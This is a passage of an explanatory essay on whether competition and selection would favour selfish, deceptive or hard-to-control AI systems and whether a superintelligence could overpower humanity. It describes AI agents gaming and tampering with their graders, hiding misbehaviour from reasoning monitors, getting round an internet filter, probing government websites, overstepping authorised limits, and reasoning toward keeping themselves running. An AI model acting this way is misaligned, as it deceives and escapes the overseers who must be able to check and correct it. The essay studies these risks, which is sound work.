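The claim that a large advantage gives control is harder to assess. The biological evidence rules out any general law that the smarter competitor wins. But most of the studies compare animals that differ only slightly, such as guppies from lines with a 15% difference in brain size, or chickadees with slightly better memories than others. We can't infer from them what happens when one side can plan years ahead in ways the other cannot understand.

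Pheasants that learn slowly sometimes survive longer than those that learn quickly, and plants make up most of the living matter on Earth. We would be just as likely to observe these facts if a superintelligence were certain to overpower us as if it were certain to fail, so they are not evidence for either outcome.

More relevant evidence comes from cases where one species was far more intelligent than another and the two competed for land or food, or one ate the other. The main examples are people and other large animals, and many of those animals died out. These cases are much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a changing climate probably contributed to some of the extinctions and the winner was always the same species. But they show that a large advantage in intelligence can be decisive, and no study of plants or chickadees contradicts that.

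Bostrom points out that gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people make the first move with AI by deciding which machines to build and what they can do.

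## Would competition favour the most capable AI systems?

People choose which AI systems to build, but they do so in competition with one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will produce selfish and powerful systems, whatever their makers intend. If this is right, there is reason to expect a superintelligence's interests to conflict with ours, as the argument for domination requires.

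### How natural selection could apply to AI

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection do not require genes, so they could apply to software. AI systems vary, because companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones, because developers modify or imitate earlier versions and reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked. Some systems also spread further than others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a design can spread to a rival product without biological reproduction.

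An AI system's fitness here is how widely its design spreads. Accuracy and low cost should help, but so could making its work look better than it is, or being so deeply built into a business that people are afraid to switch it off. Suppose one company tells its system not to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught doing so. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also break the law for profit when it expects not to be caught. If it earns more, other companies will copy it.

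By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Selection could also act quickly. In the earlier example, a variant with a 1% advantage needed about 500 generations to take over a population. If developers produced a new generation every day, that would take about 16 months.

### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet most breeds are gentle with people, because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that blind selection usually produces selfishness, but that breeders who select deliberately get whatever traits they want.

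An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is still domesticated, because GPT-5 exists as a result of OpenAI's decision to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar argument and expects selection for usefulness to produce submissive systems. It warns that their flattery could confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

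Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to be aggressive and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But they doubt that commercial competition generally makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

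Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, but a company that buys an AI system may profit from it while the harm falls on strangers, so customers' concern for their own safety won't protect everyone. Regulation and liability could provide the missing protection, as they partly did in aviation. Boudry and Friederich concede that this is harder for AI, because it has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand its workings less well.

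### Capable is not the same as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly enough to include a system that does a job so well that the person who used to do it becomes unemployed. Buyers would treat some of the behaviours this definition covers very differently from others.

| What the system does | Does its owner gain? | What buyers' choices favour |
|---|---|---|
| Does its job well | Yes | More of it |
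| Makes its work look better than it is | No | More of it, if buyers can't check |
| Helps its owner by harming others | Yes | More of it, unless the law or bad publicity makes it too expensive |
| Resists its owner's control | No | Less of it, if the owner notices and can still replace the system |

The comparison with dogs is most convincing on the question of whether AI systems would resist control. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) observes that even hostile governments would gain nothing from an AI that ignored their orders. But they might well want an AI that harmed other people, and the comparison gives no reassurance about that.

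Selection for capability could also produce a drive for power indirectly. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside and reply only to the evolutionary one. Developers could try to select against such behaviour, but they would have to recognise it.

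### When domestication would fail

Domestication would fail most clearly if AI were to "go feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, and copy itself without human supervision. The systems that copied themselves fastest would then spread, whether or not they were useful. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing in this way would be a grave danger.

Developers could also control which AI systems are copied but misjudge those systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. He assumes that scores have an upper limit and that every program has some chance of leaving an exact copy that goes on copying itself. Average scores then rise towards the highest level the programs can reach. If the score is the sum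 of real capability and success at deceiving the evaluators, both rise to their maximum.

Suppose an honest AI design has a capability of 10 and scores 10. A deceptive design has a capability of 8 but scores 11, because it gains 3 points by fooling its evaluators. If the two start in equal numbers and people allocate computing power in proportion to scores, the deceptive design will be nearly seven times as common after 20 generations, so competition will have favoured the less capable system.

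Harris's model partly answers an objection from Boudry and Friederich. They argue that a system would hide its selfishness from developers only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. In the model, deception spreads solely because it scores well, even if no program has goals. But the model does not show that deceptive programs would go on to seek power, and it assumes that deception does not affect capability.

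Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, although he accepts that programs might exploit flaws in those too. OpenAI has already had this problem. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test that year in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

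These failures arose before any customer had chosen a system. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on some objective. Customers may want honest systems, but they can only choose among those that training has produced.

Hendrycks also answers the comparison with dogs by pointing to competition. Developers choose which traits their systems have, but a developer who removes a profitable trait may lose customers to one who keeps it. He therefore sees little difference between artificial and natural selection when people select whatever keeps them competitive. Businesses may also come to depend on a system too heavily to give it up, much as nobody could now shut down the internet and redesign it to be more secure.

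Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour systems that help people, given that helping takes resources a system could use to copy itself. Their answer resembles the desert plants' bet-hedging. Systems that use the same technology can fail together. If people then restore the ones that helped them, a lineage with some helpful members recovers better.

Suppose a lineage of AI systems includes self-serving and helpful members. To use invented numbers, each self-serving system leaves three copies in a normal month and each helpful one leaves two. In one month out of ten, a shared fault stops them all, and people restart every helpful system but only a tenth of the self-serving ones. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest if 20% of its members are helpful. But if a quarter or more of the self-serving systems restarted, because people couldn't tell them apart from the helpful ones or because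 they no longer needed people, the lineage would grow fastest with no helpful members.

Developers' good intentions are therefore not enough. People must also be able to tell which systems help them, and the systems must continue to depend on people. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helpful behaviour but still leave too little of it for humans to survive.

### The best system or a cheap one?

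Even if competition favours useful systems, it may not favour the most capable ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines AI models' scores on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming with their prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best available model on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length.

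At those rates, a task that costs $1 with today's best model will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year for the same performance, or $3 to $18 with next year's best model. The programming estimate is much less certain than the others, because the data are consistent with prices not having fallen at all.

Whether the better model is worth buying depends on the task. Suppose a cheap model succeeds 80% of the time and costs 15 cents, while the best one succeeds 95% of the time and costs $5. The extra $4.85 is worth paying only if success is worth more than about $32. Most people sorting email would choose the cheap model, and a company designing a drug would probably choose the expensive one. In a contest, such as between hackers and network defenders, a small advantage may be worth almost any price. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices rather than purchases, so their results don't show how many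 buyers fall into each group.

The cheap models could therefore be the most numerous, while a few expensive ones had the most influence. We could not tell which were dominant by counting them, just as we can't with bacteria and humans.

Falling prices also lead ordinary buyers to choose more capable systems. In the earlier model of an animal's best cognitive capacity, reducing the burden of each unit from 2.5 to 0.4 raised the best capacity from 1 to 4. That is roughly a sixfold reduction, and AI prices have recently fallen by about that much each year. The burden of an animal's neurons does not fall nearly that fast. Buyers who want only an adequate system may delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they are unlikely to prevent it if the capability becomes cheap within a few years.

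### Two decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, because Anthropic had made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing. But the decision was about when to pause development, and doesn't show that the company had begun to favour selfish systems.

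OpenAI's decision in September fits the comparison with dogs better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI held back the model because it was hard to control, much as a breeder would not breed from a dog that bites. It could do so only because its tests revealed the problem, and it would have released a model that behaved well in tests and overstepped its limits later.

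Since dropping its pledge, Anthropic has halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. A company that expects to lose ground by being cautious has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

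In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that got round an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. None of these agents was feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because OpenAI still decided which systems to train and copy, although it had less control over what they did.

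On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, it is more like the pledge that Anthropic dropped than the rules that helped make flying safe.

### Planning, selection and cancer

Someone powerful may plan the long-run future, or competition may lead to an outcome that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich expect planning to matter more as intelligence increases. People already control the breeding of livestock and crops, and a superintelligence would presumably design its successors. It could also check its copies so thoroughly that accidental changes almost never survived.

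Checking copies would not prevent deliberate changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models systems that direct their own evolution and finds that, if they learn effectively enough, they adapt faster than natural selection would allow. If many such systems pursued different goals, each might plan carefully, but competition would determine whose plans spread. One system's goals would better predict the future if it were far ahead of the rest. Several companies now compete closely, so selection probably explains more than any one system's goals do, as Anthropic's change of policy suggests.

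Selection can also favour something that destroys what it depends on, as in the evolutionary suicide described earlier. Cancer is a small-scale version. A cancer cell escapes the body's limits on growth and leaves more descendants than its neighbours, until the cancer kills the body and dies with it. Healthy cells survive because they cooperate and because bodies have evolved ways to find and kill cells that escape these limits. Some people conclude from this that humanity would gain more by improving how people work together than by building ever more powerful machines.

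The patient still dies, however, and some cancers outlive their hosts. One contagious cancer has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years. Lo and Zhao find a similar difference in their model of AI. Systems that need people to restore them cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall as people disappear, but systems that can restore themselves have no such limit.

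Animals' bodies acquired their defences over hundreds of millions of years because animals with weaker defences died young and left fewer offspring. There is only one human civilisation, so it cannot improve its defences that way.
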